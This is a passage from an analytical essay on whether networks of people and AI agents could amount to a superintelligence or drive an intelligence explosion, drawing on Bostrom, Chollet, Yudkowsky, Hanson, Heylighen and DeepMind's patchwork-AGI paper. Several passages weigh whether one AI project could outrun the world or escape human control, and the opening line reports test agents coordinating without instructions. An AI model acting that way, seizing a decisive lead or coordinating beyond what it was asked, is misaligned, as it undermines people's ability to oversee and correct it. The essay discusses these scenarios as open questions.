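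A network of agents can also form without a plan. In July 2026, about 1,200 OpenAI test agents coordinated without instructions to do so.

#### Debate inside one model

A single model may be able to get some of the benefits of a group. In *Reasoning Models Generate Societies of Thought*, Kim, Lai and colleagues (2026) compared two reasoning models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, with similar models that lacked the same training in step-by-step reasoning. Across 8,262 problems, the reasoning models questioned themselves, changed perspective and reconciled conflicting views much more often, even after the researchers controlled for the models' longer reasoning.

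Kim, Lai and colleagues tested whether this behaviour improves the answers by changing the internal activity of a smaller model while it played a number puzzle. The task is to combine given numbers to reach a target, for example to make 32 from 25, 30, 3 and 4 with (30 − 25 + 3) × 4. Strengthening a feature linked to expressions of surprise in conversation, such as "Oh!", raised accuracy from 27.1 to 54.8 per cent, and suppressing it lowered accuracy to 23.8 per cent. In another experiment, models began to question themselves even though they were rewarded only for correct answers in the correct format.

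The experiment is good evidence that self-questioning helps with this puzzle, but weaker evidence of a "society" inside the model. Another language model identified the supposed participants from the text, and a person checking her own crossword might also mutter "wait, that's wrong." The strengthened feature also made the model verify its steps more often, which may explain part of the gain. Still, if a model can raise and answer its own objections, a debate among copies of it has less to add, which fits the finding that teams help strong agents less.

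### People and AI together

Vinge expected teams of people and computers to surpass either alone, and he suggested chess tournaments for them. In 2005, two American amateurs with three ordinary computers won such a tournament against grandmasters who also had computers. The amateurs were skilled at deciding which positions to analyse and which program to trust. Chess programs later became so strong that a human partner had little to add.

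*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) pooled the results of 106 experiments published between 2020 and 2023. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone but worse than the better of the two alone. The combination tended to outperform both when people were better than the AI at the task, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. It also did worse at making decisions than at creating content such as text or images.

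Adding a human partner to an AI system can make the result worse. Suppose the system diagnoses 90 of 100 patients correctly, and a doctor overrides it in 20 cases and is right in 14 of them. If she picks those cases at random, the system can be expected to get 72 of the other 80 right, for a total of 86. If her 20 cases include all ten of the system's errors, the total is 94. The benefit depends on whether she can tell when the system is likely to be wrong, which is a different skill from diagnosis.

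Most of those experiments used systems much weaker than today's, so the average is mainly of historical interest. The pattern behind it, that people have to be more selective about overriding AI as it gets better at a task, is more likely to last.

#### Forecasting in 2026

Forecasting shows how quickly the balance between people and AI can change. In February 2026 the forecasting platform Metaculus (2026) reported that professional human forecasters were still ahead of AI, and projected that AI would overtake the platform's wider community by April 2026 and the professionals by mid-2027. But on 5 September 2026 an AI system won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants, and people came third and fourth.

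A single tournament season has a limited number of questions, and luck affects the order at the top, so it is not a controlled comparison. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), whose author works with an AI forecasting company, likened earlier results to exhibition matches. The human entrants may also have used AI, since top forecasters already use it for research. In July, a Forecasting Research Institute analysis of a different set of questions found AI roughly level with the best human forecasters.

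Some of the best AI entrants are groups of models from different companies that divide up a question and then debate the answer. Their errors are probably less correlated than those of identical copies. But Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* puts general-purpose models only about six months behind the specialised systems, so an elaborate system may soon lose its advantage to a better single model.

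The success also may not extend to every kind of forecast. Experts who spoke to Astral Codex Ten thought AI was still worse than the best human forecasters at conditional questions, such as how one party's victory would affect the chance of a stock market crash. These questions often matter most to a government or company choosing between policies.

### Where networks do better and worse

The table compares networks with a single capable person or AI system. The comparison assumes that the networks' members are reasonably competent and that somebody has organised them sensibly.

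| Type of task | Network against a capable individual | Main reason or example |
|---|---|---|
| Yes-or-no questions on which most members are usually right | Exceeds, if errors are largely independent | Individual errors cancel in a vote |
| Research that splits into separate parts | Exceeds | AI teams in financial analysis |
| Problems where members can check one another's ideas | Exceeds, at least in speed | The 2009 Polymath proof |
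| Office tasks with many tools | Roughly equals | Gains from sharing work offset by the cost of messages |
| Software repairs that one agent often manages alone | Equals or falls slightly short | A team has little left to improve |
| Plans in which each step depends on the last | Falls short | AI teams in the planning game |
| A long contest against an exceptional expert | Fell short in one famous case | Kasparov against the World |
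| Decisions where a person can override a more accurate AI | Often falls short of the AI alone | People override correct answers |
| Questions that mislead most members | Falls short of anyone who sees the answer | A vote makes the common error more certain |

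## Whether a network differs in kind from a single mind

The experiments on groups and AI teams compare scores, and a difference in scores may be only a difference of degree. A claim that networks differ in kind could mean four things. A network might be unable to solve some problems that a single mind can, or the reverse. Its parts might communicate too little to count as one thinker. It might have no goals of its own, or it might not be conscious. A network could resemble a person in one of these respects and differ completely in another.

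### What problems it can solve

In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom describes three ways for a system to surpass people. A speed superintelligence does what a human mind does, but much faster. A quality superintelligence is at least as fast as a human mind and can do intellectual work that people can't do in practice, just as people can do work that chimpanzees can't. A collective superintelligence consists of many smaller intellects. According to EA Forum's *Collective superintelligence*, Bostrom requires it to far outperform any existing system "across many very general domains."

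Networks get most of their advantage from working on many pieces of a job at once. *Superintelligence 5*, a set of notes for an online reading group on Bostrom's book, gives the example of finding one fact on the internet. A person working ten times as fast would find it in a tenth of the time. Ten people searching separately would find it only a little sooner than one, because each still has to do the whole search. If the job were to find a thousand facts, ten people could match the fast person.

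AISafety.info's *Are corporations superintelligent* applies the three forms of superintelligence to companies. A company comes closest to the collective form, because it can design every part of a smartphone or sell coffee in thousands of places at once. However, Bostrom reserves the term "collective superintelligence" for systems much more powerful than today's groups. A company also couldn't write an operating system in one minute, however many people it hired.

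The economist Glen Weyl disagrees. In Harvard's *Rethinking and reframing superintelligence* (2025), he argues that "superintelligence is already all around us" in the form of corporations, democracies, religions and cultures. Groups clearly have abilities that their members lack. AI Impacts' *Coordinated human action as example of superhuman intelligence* points out that a hospital can treat many more illnesses than any one person who works there. But the hospital's advantage is breadth, and a patient with a rare disease still needs at least one doctor who can recognise it.

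#### Whether ordinary minds add up

The blogger Scott Alexander argued in *Things That Are Not Superintelligences* (2015) that no number of ordinary minds can together produce an insight that none of them could have alone. *Are corporations superintelligent* similarly argues that ten thousand average physicists working together would probably have failed to invent general relativity, Einstein's theory of gravity.

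The argument depends on whether an ordinary mind has a very small chance of the insight or none. If each of the ten thousand physicists independently has one chance in ten thousand, the chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.9999^10,000, or about 63 per cent. If each has one chance in a million, it is about 1 per cent, and if each has no chance, adding physicists never helps. Other physicists could follow Einstein's theory once he had published it, so it was not beyond human understanding. A quality superintelligence might have ideas that people could not follow even with an explanation, and Alexander's argument is strongest for those ideas.

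*Why not just think of AGI like a corporation* argues that a company usually outsmarts its competitors because a few of its decision-makers are unusually clever, not because it employs a hundred fairly clever people. This fits the World's loss to Kasparov, but it is only an impression.

The history of science is weaker evidence than it first appears. One commenter on *Superintelligence 5* used four lists of important advances to estimate that the number per scientist fell by three to four orders of magnitude between 1800 and 2000. The number of scientists probably rose by about as much, so the total number of advances stayed roughly level. The commenter blamed poor organisation, since scientists can't read most of what others discover, while another said the easy discoveries had already been made. But people who compile such lists may pick a similar number of highlights from each period.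 They also leave out the many smaller discoveries on which a modern breakthrough rests.

#### What cultures can do

Cultures provide the best reply to Alexander, because they reach results that no member could reach alone. In *The Secret of Our Success* (2015), the anthropologist Joseph Henrich describes how Tukanoan women in the Colombian Amazon prepare bitter cassava, a root that can release cyanide. They scrape, grate and wash it, separate the fibre, starch and liquid, boil the liquid, and leave the solids for two more days before baking them. A cook who tried to simplify this would probably go wrong, because boiling alone removes the bitter taste and prevents immediate illness but not chronic poisoning, which can take years to appear. The community arrived at a safe method by copying successful people over generations, without anyone having to understand the chemistry.

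A group can therefore reach a result without anyone having the insight that explains it. But this process is slow, and it works only if partial improvements bring some benefit, so that people have a reason to keep them. It can work for a recipe, which can improve one step at a time, but it may not work for a theory of gravity, because half a theory may predict nothing that anyone can test.

People working together can also produce results too large for one mind. The proof that classifies the finite simple groups, the building blocks of a branch of algebra, runs to more than 10,000 pages written by about a hundred mathematicians. But each step was within the ability of some individual mathematician, so the proof is a better example of thought on a larger scale than of a new kind of thought.

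Bostrom also distinguishes a system's direct reach, which is what it can do itself, from its indirect reach, which includes what it can do by first building something else. No group of people could calculate a trillion digits of pi by hand, but people have built computers that can. Bostrom argues that each form of superintelligence could eventually create the other two, so their indirect reach is the same. A network might therefore build a machine capable of insights that the network couldn't have itself.

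In principle, a group could have an insight that none of its members has. Suppose billions of people each imitated a few of the neurons in Einstein's brain and passed the signals on by telephone. If they did this accurately for long enough, the network would work out general relativity, though none of them would need to understand physics. In practice this would not work, because one neuron may send signals to thousands of others many times a second. Alexander is probably right about any group that people could organise today, but the main obstacle is how little its members can tell one another.

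### How tightly it is integrated

People exchange information slowly. In a study of 17 languages, Christophe Coupé and colleagues (2019) found that speech carries about 39 bits a second, where one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question with equally likely answers. According to *Professional or Amateur?*, a paper on working memory, speakers average about six syllables a second, and languages have similar information rates because faster speakers put less information into each syllable. For example, eight syllables a second at 5 bits each carry as much as five at 8 bits each. Writing doesn't help much, since people read at only 28 to 45 bits a second, according to *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026).

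The connections inside a brain carry far more information than speech does. According to *Intrinsic organization of the corpus callosum*, about 200 million nerve fibres run through the corpus callosum, the main bridge between the two halves of the brain. Nobody knows exactly how much information they carry, but one estimate implies about ten bits a second for each fibre from the eye. If each fibre in the corpus callosum carried a tenth of that, the total would be 200 million bits a second, or about five million times the rate of speech.

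These connections help produce a single view of the world. Each half of the brain receives input from only the opposite half of the visual field, and *The Corpus Callosum and the Visual Cortex* describes how the fibres combine the two into one representation. Two people who each see half of a painting can describe their halves to each other, but neither will see the whole.

Surgeons have sometimes cut the corpus callosum to treat severe epilepsy. In experiments, patients who have had this operation often can't name an object shown only on the left, because the image reaches the right half of the brain and speech usually depends on the left half. Yet most of them manage everyday life well, which suggests that a system can lose a great deal of integration and remain intelligent. The two halves are still not like two separate people, because they share a body and some deeper connections.

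The rate of information flow also depends on what counts as information. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) discusses a survey by the neuroscientists Jieyu Zheng and Markus Meister, who estimated that people type, remember and make decisions at only about 10 bits a second. They counted only information that changes the outcome of a task. A typist who presses ten keys a second produces about 10 bits a second, because English is so predictable that each letter carries only about one bit. Pressing a key harder adds no information because it doesn't change the text. The figure is contested, but *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* also puts the step-by-step part of human thought at only tens of bits a second.

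Speech may therefore be fast enough to convey conclusions about as quickly as people reach them, but it can't convey the processing behind them. A radiologist can say in a few seconds that there is a tumour in the left lung, but her student has to look at thousands of scans to learn to see one.

#### How copies of an AI model can share more

Geoffrey Hinton, who shared the 2024 Nobel Prize in Physics for his work on neural networks, has argued in lectures since 2023 that copies of an AI model can share this kind of skill directly. A model stores what it has learned in its weights, the numbers that set the strength of its connections. Copies can pool their learning in three steps:

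1. Many copies start with identical weights, and each receives different data.
2. Each copy calculates how its weights should change to fit its own data.
3. The system averages these changes and applies the result to every copy.

If a thousand copies of a model each read a different thousand books, every copy can learn from all million by sharing weights. People can't do this because no two brains have the same wiring, so a connection strength that is useful in a radiologist's brain would be useless in her student's. People exchange sentences instead, and Hinton compares the 100 or so bits in a typical sentence with the trillion weights that a large model may have.

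The advantage is real, but smaller than the figure of a trillion numbers suggests. Yujun Lin and colleagues reported in 2017 that 99.9 per cent of the information copies exchanged in this kind of training was redundant. The remaining 0.1 per cent of a trillion numbers is still a billion numbers.

This sharing also happens mostly during training. Once a company releases a model, its weights usually stay fixed, and copies that work for different customers learn nothing from one another. Copies that work together typically exchange text, as people do. They could instead pass on their internal states, the lists of numbers that a model computes as it processes text. If a model chooses its next word or part of a word from 100,000 options, each choice carries at most about 17 bits. An internal state of 10,000 numbers with 16 bits each can hold 160,000 bits, nearly 10,000 times as many. Much of that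 capacity may again be redundant, and the receiving model must be able to interpret the state, which is easiest if both are copies of the same model.

Copies that share more also become more alike, which makes their errors harder to correct by voting. If they shared every change in their weights and every internal state, it would be hard to say whether they were a network or one mind running on many machines. Engineers can therefore adjust how closely AI systems are integrated. Speaking and reading limit people without brain implants to a low degree of integration.

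### Whether it has goals of its own

Schneider expects global brain networks to "evolve goals". *Intelligence explosion in organizations, or why I'm not worried about the singularity* notes that economists routinely model organisations as having preferences, and treats this as one reason to call them intelligent. But such a description can be useful without being literally true, like the description of a thermostat as preferring 20 degrees.

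The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit use a stricter test in *Group Agency* (2011). An agent must represent how the world is, have some motivation for how it should be, and be able to act on both. It must also keep its judgements reasonably consistent. A group can't ensure this by taking a majority vote on each question, even if every member is perfectly consistent.

Suppose three engineers, Ann, Ben and Cara, advise a town about a bridge. They vote on three propositions, as in List and Pettit's examples.

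| | Traffic exceeds 10,000 cars a day | If traffic exceeds 10,000 cars a day, the bridge needs repair | The bridge needs repair |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ann | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Ben | Yes | No | No |
| Cara | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

Ann accepts both premises, so she supports the repair. Ben thinks the bridge can cope with the traffic, and Cara thinks the traffic is lighter, so both can consistently reject the repair. But a majority accepts each premise and a majority rejects the repair, so the majority views contradict each other.

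List and Pettit proved in 2002 that this problem isn't peculiar to majority voting. No procedure can guarantee complete and consistent group judgements on connected propositions like these if it meets three conditions:

- It works for every consistent combination of individual views.
- It gives every member's views equal weight.
- It decides each proposition only from the members' views on that proposition, using the same rule each time.

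One solution is to drop the last condition. The engineers could vote on the two premises and derive the conclusion from the results. They would then recommend the repair even though two of the three oppose it. List and Pettit conclude that a group's judgement may differ from what most of its members think on the same question. They therefore regard a well-organised group as an agent in its own right, though it consists only of its members and their arrangements.

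This is a good reason to take group agents seriously, but it doesn't make them independent of people. If the engineers voted only on the conclusion, they would recommend no repair, so whoever chooses the procedure also chooses the result. Ben could also stop the repair by falsely voting no on the traffic question.

A group can also pursue a goal that few of its members hold. In *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018), Alexander gives Facebook as an example. Its people know that others value meaningful offline relationships, so in a sense the company "knows" this too, but it has no incentive to use that knowledge. He regards corporations as one kind of non-human optimiser, but warns against pushing the comparison with AI too far. He also denies that the dangers of corporations show that worries about superintelligent AI are absurd.

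By List and Pettit's test, a company with a working board is an agent, but a stock market isn't, because nothing in the market collects the traders' judgements into one consistent view and acts on it. Many online networks are like the market in this way. A global brain made up of separately owned AI services would need some way to settle contradictions and act on the result before it had goals as a whole.

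Copies of one AI model might become a group agent more easily than people do. *Superintelligence 5* lists shared goals as one advantage of copying a digital mind. Copies with the same information would also tend to vote alike, so the engineers' contradiction would rarely arise. But copies that had read different reports could disagree as Ann, Ben and Cara did, and they would need a procedure too.

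### Whether it is conscious

In *Troubles with Functionalism* (1978), the philosopher Ned Block imagined China imitating a brain. Each of a billion people does the job of one neuron and communicates with the right people by two-way radio. Together they control an artificial body for an hour.

Block was arguing against functionalism, the view that a mental state is defined by what it does, not by what it is made of. On this view, pain is whatever state is caused by bodily damage and leads to things like crying out and wanting relief. If the nation has states with the same causes and effects, functionalism implies that the nation itself feels pain, separately from anything its people feel. Block found it hard to believe that the nation would have any conscious experience.

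His reaction is weak evidence, even though many readers share it. Someone who had never heard of brains might find it just as hard to believe that a kilogram or so of wet tissue could feel pain. Pointing out that none of the billion people feels the nation's pain does not strengthen the case, because no single neuron feels a person's pain either.

In *If Materialism Is True, the United States Is Probably Conscious* (2015), Eric Schwitzgebel, who co-wrote the paper on strange intelligence, applies this point to a real nation. He starts from materialism, the view that everything, including the mind, is physical. Most materialists accept that rabbits are conscious, and that aliens with very different bodies could be. Schwitzgebel imagines mammoth-like aliens with millions of insects in their heads that exchange signals and take the place of a brain. If these aliens behaved as intelligently as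 people do, it would seem prejudiced to deny that they were conscious just because their parts were separate animals.

He then argues that the United States has the features materialists usually look for. It takes in information about its surroundings and responds to threats. It represents itself, for example through a census, and its parts exchange huge amounts of information. If a tenth of its roughly 340 million people are listening to someone at once, they receive about 1.3 billion bits a second in total. That is more than the rough estimate for the corpus callosum, although many of those people are hearing the same broadcast.

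Schwitzgebel argues that materialists must either accept the strange conclusion that the United States is conscious or find a principled reason to reject it. They could object that the country is far worse than a person at holding a conversation or carrying out a coherent plan, but rabbits can't hold a conversation, so materialists who consider rabbits conscious would need some other standard to exclude the country.

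#### The exclusion rule

Integrated information theory, which the neuroscientist Giulio Tononi first proposed in 2004, is one such standard. It measures consciousness by Φ (phi), roughly the extent to which a system's parts affect one another in ways that would be lost if the system were divided. Under the theory's exclusion rule, when systems overlap, only the one with the highest Φ is conscious.

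Suppose Ann's brain and Ben's brain each have a Φ of 100, while the system they form when they talk has a Φ of 5. Then Ann and Ben are conscious, but the pair isn't. Similarly, a nation isn't conscious if each citizen's brain is more integrated than the nation as a whole.

Oddly, the rule implies that if engineers linked the two brains so closely that the pair's Φ rose to 150, the pair would become one conscious system, and Ann and Ben would stop being conscious as separate people. A tiny increase in the pair's Φ, from 99 to 101, might cause this with no noticeable change in their behaviour at that moment.

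Another of Block's thought experiments counts against any rule of this kind. He imagined tiny intelligent aliens who build spaceships that behave exactly like the particles in ordinary matter. If a person ate food made of these ships, the ships would gradually become part of her brain. It is hard to believe that she would lose consciousness merely because some of her parts were now conscious. Under integrated information theory, she might stay conscious if her brain still had a higher Φ than any of the aliens, but then the aliens inside her would not be conscious.

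In 2023 more than a hundred researchers signed an open letter calling integrated information theory pseudoscience, and nobody can calculate Φ for a whole brain, let alone a nation. The theory is therefore not a secure reason to deny that networks are conscious, though Block's and Schwitzgebel's arguments don't securely establish that they are.

A network could match human intelligence without being conscious, since people can test what it achieves without knowing whether it feels anything. According to integrated information theory, even a computer that perfectly simulated a human brain might have almost no consciousness, because consciousness depends on the machine's physical connections and not on the program it runs. Such a machine could do the same research as the person it copied. If a network were conscious, people might have duties towards it, but consciousness would not make it any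 better at designing computer chips.

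## Whether the explosion would happen in a society and not a single mind

A network doesn't have to be conscious, or even unified, to help build better AI. Some critics of the singularity hypothesis argue that only a network could keep improving AI for long, because intelligence grows in societies and an isolated machine has no society. They reject the idea that a single machine could improve itself in a laboratory and then overtake the world. Their argument counts against the hypothesis itself only if machines can neither join a society nor form their own.

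### Ability that comes from culture

François Chollet, the creator of the deep learning software Keras, made this case in a 2017 essay, "The impossibility of intelligence explosion". Yudkowsky's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (MIRI, 2017) quotes the essay at length and answers it point by point.

Chollet regards the brain as one part of a system that also includes a body, an environment, other people and a culture. Children who grow up without human contact don't develop human abilities, and a brilliant person born 10,000 years ago would never have learned to read. People with exceptionally high IQs don't gain exceptional power over the world. Chollet expects a superhuman AI to face the same limits.

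Chollet also thinks that civilisation as a whole will create superhuman AI, through billions of people who have accumulated books, computers and mathematics over thousands of years. If so, a single AI could not design something smarter than itself, just as a single person can't. Civilisation already improves itself, since scientists use their discoveries to make better tools and then use those tools to make more discoveries. In his view, this loop has produced only linear progress because some part of it always becomes a bottleneck. For example, researchers have to study for longer and specialise more narrowly, and a system with smarter parts has more trouble coordinating them.

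Yudkowsky accepts that a mind needs experience but doesn't accept that it must need a lot. AlphaGo Zero, a program for the board game Go, learned by playing against itself and was far better than any human within three days. Human players had needed generations of teachers and recorded games to get as good as they were. This refutes any general rule that one system can't outdo a civilisation, but Go is an unusually easy case. A computer can simulate the whole game from a few rules, whereas nobody can simulate a new drug or a chip factory well enough to skip real-world trials.

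His reply about exceptional people is stronger. Human brains all have nearly the same design, and nobody has had one 100 times larger or 10,000 times faster than normal. The achievements of the cleverest people are therefore poor evidence of what a mind that different could do, just as the achievements of the cleverest chimpanzee are poor evidence of what humans can do.

Chollet also denies that general intelligence exists, on the strength of a theorem that no method beats random guessing across all possible problems. Yudkowsky answers with Laplace's rule for predicting a coin that may be biased. After M heads and N tails, the rule puts the chance that the next throw is heads at

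(M + 1) / (M + N + 2)

After 150 heads and 75 tails, this is 151/227, or about two-thirds. The rule soon adapts to any fixed bias, and it loses very little if the coin is fair. The rule would be useless in a world where past throws had no connection with future ones. The theorem gives such worlds as much weight as any other, but the real world has patterns, and a method that finds many kinds of pattern is general enough for practical purposes.

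Yudkowsky imagines AI researchers whose brains run 1,000 times faster, with access to computers but not to new physical experiments. He guesses that bottlenecks might then limit AI progress to 50 times its normal speed. This figure is not based on data, but if it is right, one year would bring fifty years of progress even with 95 per cent of the speedup lost. That is far more than the weak version needs.

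He largely agrees with Chollet that science has lately advanced at a steady pace, but he blames human bureaucracy and doesn't expect a single unified agent to have that problem. His argument is incomplete, because a laboratory with thousands of AI agents would also need some kind of organisation. Elsewhere in the reply he says it matters little whether there are a hundred agents or one, as long as they pursue goals coherently. That removes much of the disagreement. Chollet is right that ability depends on surroundings, but an AI system that can read the internet, run software and commission experiments can use many of civilisation's tools.

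### Intelligence and techne

Jebari and Lundborg (2018), in *The intelligence explosion revisited*, distinguish intelligence, the cognitive capacity of an individual, from "techne", a more general ability to solve problems, for example with the help of technology. Human intelligence has changed little over historical time, while techne has improved enormously. A Roman engineer may have been as clever as a modern one, but he had no steel cables or computer models to help him build a bridge.

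Techne also varies more from person to person than intelligence does. Jebari and Lundborg conclude that if machines overtake human techne, the transition will probably be prolonged rather than explosive, so human organisations could control AI.

The variation matters because a wider range takes longer to cross. Suppose the most capable people have twice the intelligence of the least capable but 100 times the techne. A machine whose ability doubles every year would cross the range of intelligence in one year and the range of techne in 6.6 years. If it doubled every two months instead, it would cross the range of techne in about 13 months. The width of the range therefore can't rule out an explosion unless we also assume a growth rate, and the growth rate is the point in dispute.

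Machines may also acquire techne faster than people do. A new employee needs months to learn a laboratory's software, while a new copy of an AI model starts with every skill the original had. But copying a model doesn't copy other parts of techne, such as owning a factory or having a customer's trust. AI research needs only a narrow share of the world's techne, mostly code, chips and data, which AI companies already have. The distinction therefore gives more reason to doubt that a clever machine could quickly take over the world than that it could speed up AI research.

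### Many small improvements or a few private insights

In 2008 Hanson and Yudkowsky argued on a blog about whether one AI project could outrun everyone else. *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky 2013) collects the posts, in which "foom" means a very sudden explosion.

Hanson imagined a company called UberTool that uses its tools to improve its tools, keeping its main improvements secret until it is efficient enough to dominate most industries. The closest real example he knew of was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that people use computers to develop better computer tools. In 1968 his team demonstrated the mouse, video conferencing and linked documents. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s, and its inventions never made the team radically more productive, even at improving its own tools. Hanson attributed this to the thousands of small insights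 that a useful tool needs, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

Yudkowsky thought that AI projects would have little to share, because two AI systems with different designs would store a concept such as "apple" in incompatible forms, and neither could use the other's. A project could therefore get ahead with little help from the rest of the field, which could use little of that project's work. Hanson replied that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible varieties and then converge on common standards, and that groups that share standards tend to beat people who start from scratch.

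In *Debating Yudkowsky*, an Overcoming Bias post written after a second debate in 2011, Hanson reduced the dispute to how "chunky" the undiscovered insights into thinking are. If one insight let an AI find the next faster than all rival teams put together, the team that built the AI could take off alone. If progress consists mostly of small improvements, no team gets far ahead. Both men appealed to human evolution. Yudkowsky saw the human lead over chimpanzees as a sign that better brain designs bring huge gains. Hanson credited culture, which he thought brings only minor benefits until a species has enough of it to keep passing discoveries on.

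Later developments have not fully supported either position. Hanson had hopes for Cyc, a project to enter common-sense knowledge into a computer by hand, and *Yudkowsky vs Hanson on FOOM*, a later scoring of the debate, judges that Yudkowsky was obviously right to dismiss it. Hanson had also called it "pure fantasy" that raw data and the right design could produce human-level intelligence, and language models have come closer to doing so than he expected. But he had also said that AI would have to inherit large parts of human knowledge, and language models do inherit it from their data, most of which is text that people wrote.

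Recent history also suggests that the size of an insight doesn't determine whether it stays private. The transformer, the basic design of today's language models, was a simple and powerful idea, but its inventors published it, so everyone could use it. OpenAI's Sam Altman has described GPT-4 as the product of many small improvements over its predecessor. A company can keep such improvements secret, as Anthropic did with details of its research in METR's assessment.

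Small insights might even favour a single project. One commenter on Hanson's summary pointed out that the first AI researcher to surpass the best human could produce ten or a hundred times as many insights a week. A company that ran thousands of these researchers would have its own community of tool builders. It would still lack the varied users Hanson considers important, since the researchers would mostly be copies with similar habits. That would limit how long the company could work without the rest of the world, but might not prevent it from gaining a lead of a year or two.

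Yudkowsky's most extreme timetable looks weaker now. In 2008 he suggested that an explosion would take either less than a week or more than a century. He reasoned that a machine performing two billion steps a second would need about six days for 10^15 steps and about 160 years for 10^19, and that the interval between those two step counts is narrow on a logarithmic scale. He called this a naive version of the argument. Training one new model takes months, so a software loop today would take a length of time he thought unlikely.

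### Heylighen's distributed singularity

Heylighen, who tried to work out how a global brain would think, makes the strictest version of the social argument. In *Brain in a Vat Cannot Break Out* (2012), a reply to Chalmers, he argues that intelligence depends on rich interaction with the outside world through a body's senses and movements. On this view, a closed system, like a brain kept alive in a vat, could not become superhuman just by thinking. Heylighen expects superhuman intelligence to emerge only in a self-organising network of people, computers and other technologies.

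Chalmers answered that if bodies and culture are essential to intelligence, engineers can provide them. They could give an AI a robot body and surround it with other intelligent systems, or simulate a brain together with its physical and cultural environment. Either would take more resources, and in a cautious estimate he allowed an extra century for it. He argues only that human-level AI will arrive within centuries, so his argument still holds with that delay, but a delay that long would rule out an explosion in the next decade.

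Heylighen also suggested that a machine without values of its own would slow down until its progress levelled off. Chalmers pointed out that, by Heylighen's account, values come from a rich environment, so a machine that lives in one shouldn't have this problem. Present AI systems have read a large part of what humanity has written and talk with millions of people, but most have no body. They are not cut off from the world, so Heylighen's objection does not apply to them in its simple form. It applies better to subjects where text is a poor substitute for trying things out.

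In *Global Brain*, Last (2020) calls Heylighen's alternative a "distributed singularity" and suggests that it could bring more intelligence, cooperation and abundance. Its main weakness is that it would be slow. Chalmers raised this point against Hanson, who had said that culture and rising IQ scores would eventually produce vast intelligence without AI. Average IQ scores have risen by about three points a decade, a rate that would add 90 points in 300 years. Culture has improved human abilities more than that, but by Hanson's own account it took about 100,000 years to produce a gain comparable to the step from mouse to human. A global brain that relied mainly on people would therefore grow too slowly for an explosion, and one that relied mainly on machines would need much the same AI progress as the standard hypothesis requires.

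*Dialogue 11.1* (2015), a response to a paper that predicted a benevolent global brain, objects that individual AI systems might become superintelligent and dominant before such a network could flourish. Heylighen's argument rules this out only if a single system can't get enough contact with the world, but a company can give its AI a great deal of contact.

### An explosion that may have begun

Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas (2026), who work with Google, claim in *Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* that the social explosion is already here. They argue that earlier leaps in intelligence came from new forms of social life rather than better individual brains. Primate intelligence grew with the size of social groups. Language let each generation build on the last, and writing, law and bureaucracy moved knowledge into institutions. A Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts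 did not understand how the accounts served the whole economy, so the researchers consider the system functionally more intelligent than he was.

Language models continue this series because they learn from the record of human communication. Evans and colleagues expect the next leap to come from eight billion people working with hundreds of billions of AI agents or more. An agent with a hard problem could copy itself, give each copy part of the work and combine the results. Each copy could do the same with its part. The researchers see early signs of this leap in mixed teams of people and AI, in the debates inside reasoning models, and in Moltbook, a social network for AI agents.

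Their history is plausible but one-sided, since human brains also grew as human societies did. They also use "explosion" for changes that took thousands of years. Intelligence could be entirely social and still grow at an ordinary pace, in which case neither version of the singularity hypothesis would be true. The evidence about debates inside models comes from a study that two of the three co-wrote, and a single mind checking itself may explain part of the result.

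Better models would produce most of the same signs as better organisation, so a fair test has to separate the two. Suppose a model solves 40 of 100 research problems alone and 45 in a team with the same computing budget. If next year's model solves 60 alone and 65 in a team, the model has improved, but working in a team still adds only 5 problems. If the original model solves 80 in a better organised team on the same budget, the improvement comes from the organisation. For an explosion, the teams would also have to design better teams, which would design better ones still, with gains that grew larger or arrived sooner each time.

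Nobody has shown yet that the explosion would happen in a society and not a single mind. In the experiments by Kim, Gu and colleagues, adding agents on a fixed budget made almost no difference on average. METR's assessment fits the social view better, because Anthropic's staff attributed the company's gains mainly to people working with AI. But that description also covers a single researcher with a better tool, so it doesn't show that a new kind of society produced the gains.

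### General intelligence from a patchwork

A more testable proposal comes from Google DeepMind. In *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) suggest that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do any task people routinely do, may first appear in a "patchwork" of agents, none of which is general. In their example, a coordinator and three specialists together produce a financial report that none of them could produce alone.

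Cost is one reason to expect the explosion to happen in a society and not a single mind. The best model is too expensive for most tasks, so companies use cheaper specialists and need ways to pass work among them. Shared protocols now let agents from different makers exchange information and requests. As connecting agents gets cheaper, the network could grow denser and more capable. It might improve gradually, or suddenly if someone introduced a much better way to assign the work. People could be part of the network too, and Tomašev and colleagues would still count it as a patchwork AGI, in a weaker sense, if the agents set the goals and gave people only narrow jobs.

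The example is well chosen, because AI teams did best at financial analysis in the experiments. The same teams did far worse than a single agent at step-by-step planning. A patchwork might therefore cover many subjects but still fail at tasks that need one continuous line of thought, in which case it wouldn't be general. The hypothesis also becomes less interesting as single models improve, because they leave fewer gaps for specialists to fill.

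Tomašev and colleagues list several advantages that AI groups have over human ones. Agents can communicate at high speed, and copies of one model are less likely to have conflicting aims. One coordinator can deal with every agent directly, so the group needs fewer layers of management. They think the group's intelligence may rise with the number of agents and connections if enough computing power is available. These advantages address several of the reasons Chollet gives for why human organisations slow down as they grow, though sending messages still takes resources.

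### A society inside a laboratory

The social argument assumes that an AI system works alone, but thousands of AI copies working together are also a society. They can divide up research, check one another's results and keep records for their successors. They also start with much of what humanity has written down. If intelligence grows in societies, that is a reason to expect more from such a group.

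The social argument doesn't refute the weak version, because a burst of progress matters just as much whether one mind or ten thousand agents produce it, and whether or not people help. If the argument is right, the burst could still be shorter, because agents that are near-identical copies may soon run out of new ideas and need new data, experiments or people.

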